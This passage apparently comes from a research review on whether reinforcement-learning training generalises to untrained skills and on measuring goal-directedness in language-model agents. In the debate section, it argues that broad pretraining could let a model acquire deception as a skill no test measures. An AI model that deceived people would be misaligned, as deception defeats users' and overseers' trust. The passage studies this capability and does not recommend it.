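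Researchers still disagree about how often this happens in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that its original model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the original had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result, but limits its conclusion to its own method. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes evidence that ProRL, a much longer kind of training, extended what a model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, though the gains levelled off on others.

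### Skills that nobody tests

In their 2023 debate, Monroe argued that a system trained on automatically graded tests should not develop a useful skill, such as deception, that no test measures. Demski replied that a system might have a skill it wasn't specifically trained in. A chess engine can't play other games, he said, but a general system trained on many games might play some it had never encountered.

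Several experiments, mostly in mathematics, test how far training carries over. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that combined two of them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The search training in Zhai and colleagues' experiment also left the model's mathematics score unchanged. These results support Monroe's view of narrow training.

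Results are better when training includes some combined problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first shown worked examples of two-part problems then learned, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model shown only the separate parts didn't improve. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on three-part problems after practising on two-part ones, compared with 40.3% after ordinary practice. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with and to build solutions with new structures, though some structures remained difficult.

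The evidence on agents in unfamiliar surroundings is also mixed. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) say that agents built on language models often collapse when the rules of their environment change, such as the available actions or the feedback they receive. They recommend training on many environments with different rules instead of on more tasks in the same environment. Their position paper argues for Demski's kind of breadth but doesn't test whether it works. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a current model can work out rules it hasn't been told. The scores are weaker evidence that a skill can appear without training, because developers could have trained the model on similar games.

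Demski has the better argument about language models in general. PaLM's success with the ReAct prompt is an early example of a skill its developers had not specifically trained. In the deception example, Monroe also overlooks that the pretraining loss grades a model on predicting almost everything people write about, including the deception in crime novels, accounts of fraud and discussions of poker. However, a model that predicts a liar's next sentence well may still be unable to deceive somebody over a long conversation, so broad training makes an untested skill possible but does not determine how good it will be.

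### Separating goals from ability

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it fully. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest printer from ten shops. If it can read prices accurately but checks only three shops, better reading won't help. Measures of *goal-directedness* are meant to detect this second kind of failure.

In 2024, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera proposed measuring how well a policy could be explained as nearly optimal for some simple reward, and tried this in small decision processes. The method works when we can calculate the best policy, but an agent that tries hard but lacks skill will also fall short of that policy.

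Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by asking how fully a model uses its abilities. They measured those abilities on smaller tasks, then compared the model's performance on a larger task with the performance those abilities would allow. In the printer example, suppose the agent saves £12, when choosing a shop at random would save nothing on average and checking every price with its usual accuracy would save £20. We could then say it used 60% of its ability. An agent that often misread prices might save less but still score higher if it checked every shop. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

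*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a study that first tested an agent's basic abilities and then changed its task. The agent coped with changes that didn't alter the difficulty and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected it. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, because behaviour alone may not distinguish a weak goal from a weak ability.

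These measures could help show what agent training adds. A trained agent that recovers better from errors might have become better at repairing them, or just less likely to give up. Persistence doesn't seem to explain the trained model's advantage in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. Both the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning stopped benefiting from extra searches after about two, but the trained model more often turned the results into a correct answer.
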